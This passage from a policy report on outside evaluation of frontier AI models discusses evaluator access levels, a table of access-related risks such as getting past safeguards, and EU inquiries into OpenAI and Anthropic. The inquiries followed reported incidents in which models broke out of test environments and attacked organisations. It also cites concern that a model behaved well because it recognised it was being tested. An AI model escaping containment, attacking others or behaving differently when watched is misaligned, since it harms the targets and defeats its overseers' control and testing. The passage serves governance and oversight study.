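The evaluation probably reaches AAL-1 at most. Brundage and colleagues describe that level as the peak of current practice, and evaluators can learn little about the company as a whole from a test lasting a few days. The low position on both scales means that a clean result was weak evidence, not that the evaluators worked badly or that the model was dangerous.

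Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely behaved deceptively in the tests, but its evaluators at Apollo were concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. More days of ordinary questions might not have settled this. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell whether awareness of the test explains a model's good behaviour.

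In another case, OpenAI gave METR access to chains of thought and confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This helped METR interpret its tests, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement about those results. A published internal report would have given outsiders something to check.

Companies have sometimes gone further on a single aspect. OpenAI and Anthropic let UK and US government evaluators test several versions of their safety filters and told them about known weaknesses, which is part of AL2. OpenAI has also let outside evaluators fine-tune a model. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, or more information about training data than AL1 requires.

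AAL-2 doesn't seem to have become normal practice since then. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues still found that companies decided on access case by case and that no shared international standard existed. A company may have privately bought a more thorough audit, but outsiders couldn't assume that the leading companies had.

### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. An evaluator who learns how to get past a safety filter has knowledge that criminals could use. One who works for several companies may unintentionally pass ideas between them. Even log probabilities can reveal a model's width. A malicious evaluator could also use a version without safeguards to help carry out a cyberattack.

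Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which types of access create which risks. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from companies, governments and research groups. Google supported the project. The researchers rated a risk as high if the access was a main route to the harm, medium if it clearly helped and low if it contributed little. The table shows some of their ratings.

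| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Queries and outputs** | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| **Reading the internals** | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| **Changing the internals** | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| **Training data** | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

They conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access and that no kind is free of risk. The first conclusion gives developers a reason to let evaluators read activations before letting them alter weights. The second needs qualifying because an evaluator who asks ordinary questions adds very little to the risk that someone will copy the model when companies already sell queries to millions of customers.

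The ratings rest on expert opinion, research and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of their examples involve an evaluator. In one, American prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets. In another, a Chinese company may have copied OpenAI's models through the public interface. The closest case is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete weights ended up on a file-sharing network.

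That case is a strong argument against sending evaluators a copy of the weights. It is a much weaker argument against letting them work through the developer's interface or in a secure room, where they have no copy to leak. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments from which nobody can export data, passwords that expire automatically, security checks on staff and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Charnock and colleagues add audit trails and accounts limited to what each evaluator needs. Other industries already use most of these measures.

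Some of these controls could undermine the evaluation they protect. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries. But under the Code, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. The rule makes sense because a company that saw the questions could train its model to pass. The two sides need to settle this before testing starts. The evaluators could agree to limited logging, or a separate security team could hold the logs and keep them from the people who train the model.

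The newest technical tools may not be ready for routine use. A *secure enclave*, for example, is a protected part of a computer where an evaluator can test a model without seeing it and without showing the company the test. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations reliably.

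The objection about staff time is perhaps the hardest to answer. Company staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. Hurel and colleagues add to this work by making developers responsible for all the technical controls on their list. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms to reduce negotiation. This would save some time, but engineers would still have to build the interface.

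A longer test can also delay a release or cover the wrong version of the model. If a company keeps training its model during the 20 business days, evaluators may report on a version that customers never see. The company could freeze the model for a month, which is expensive, or give evaluators an early version for most of the work and the final one for a shorter check. The second option seems reasonable for small changes, but only if evaluators can find out what changed.

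AL2 is still realistic for a leading company despite these drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues think it is "clearly within reach", since a company can offer fine-tuning and log probabilities through an interface without sharing the weights. AL3 is harder to judge because nobody had publicly tried it in an outside evaluation of a closed model.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they weren't simple, despite their title, "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen,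 did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests.

The requests came a few weeks after the first news of the break-outs. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* mentions a special meeting on models escaping control, which the Commission's scientific advisers held on 9 October.

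Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

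As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

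The Commission should probably start with documents. It could use its Article 92 powers to test whether a model would try to break out again, but a new test wouldn't show how a company had isolated its computers in July or what its staff knew about the danger. To find that out, the Commission needs to see configuration records and internal messages, and talk to the people who ran the tests.

The Commission may not have a legal right to hold the companies responsible for what those records show. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests during which the models escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Code supports a broad approach, since companies that follow it agree to manage risks throughout a model's development, including before release. They also agree to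 report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's powers beyond the Act.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Such a team could have checked the test computers before the models used them, instead of asking for the records afterwards. But if the lawyers are right about research, the companies could argue that the Act gives officials no right to be there.
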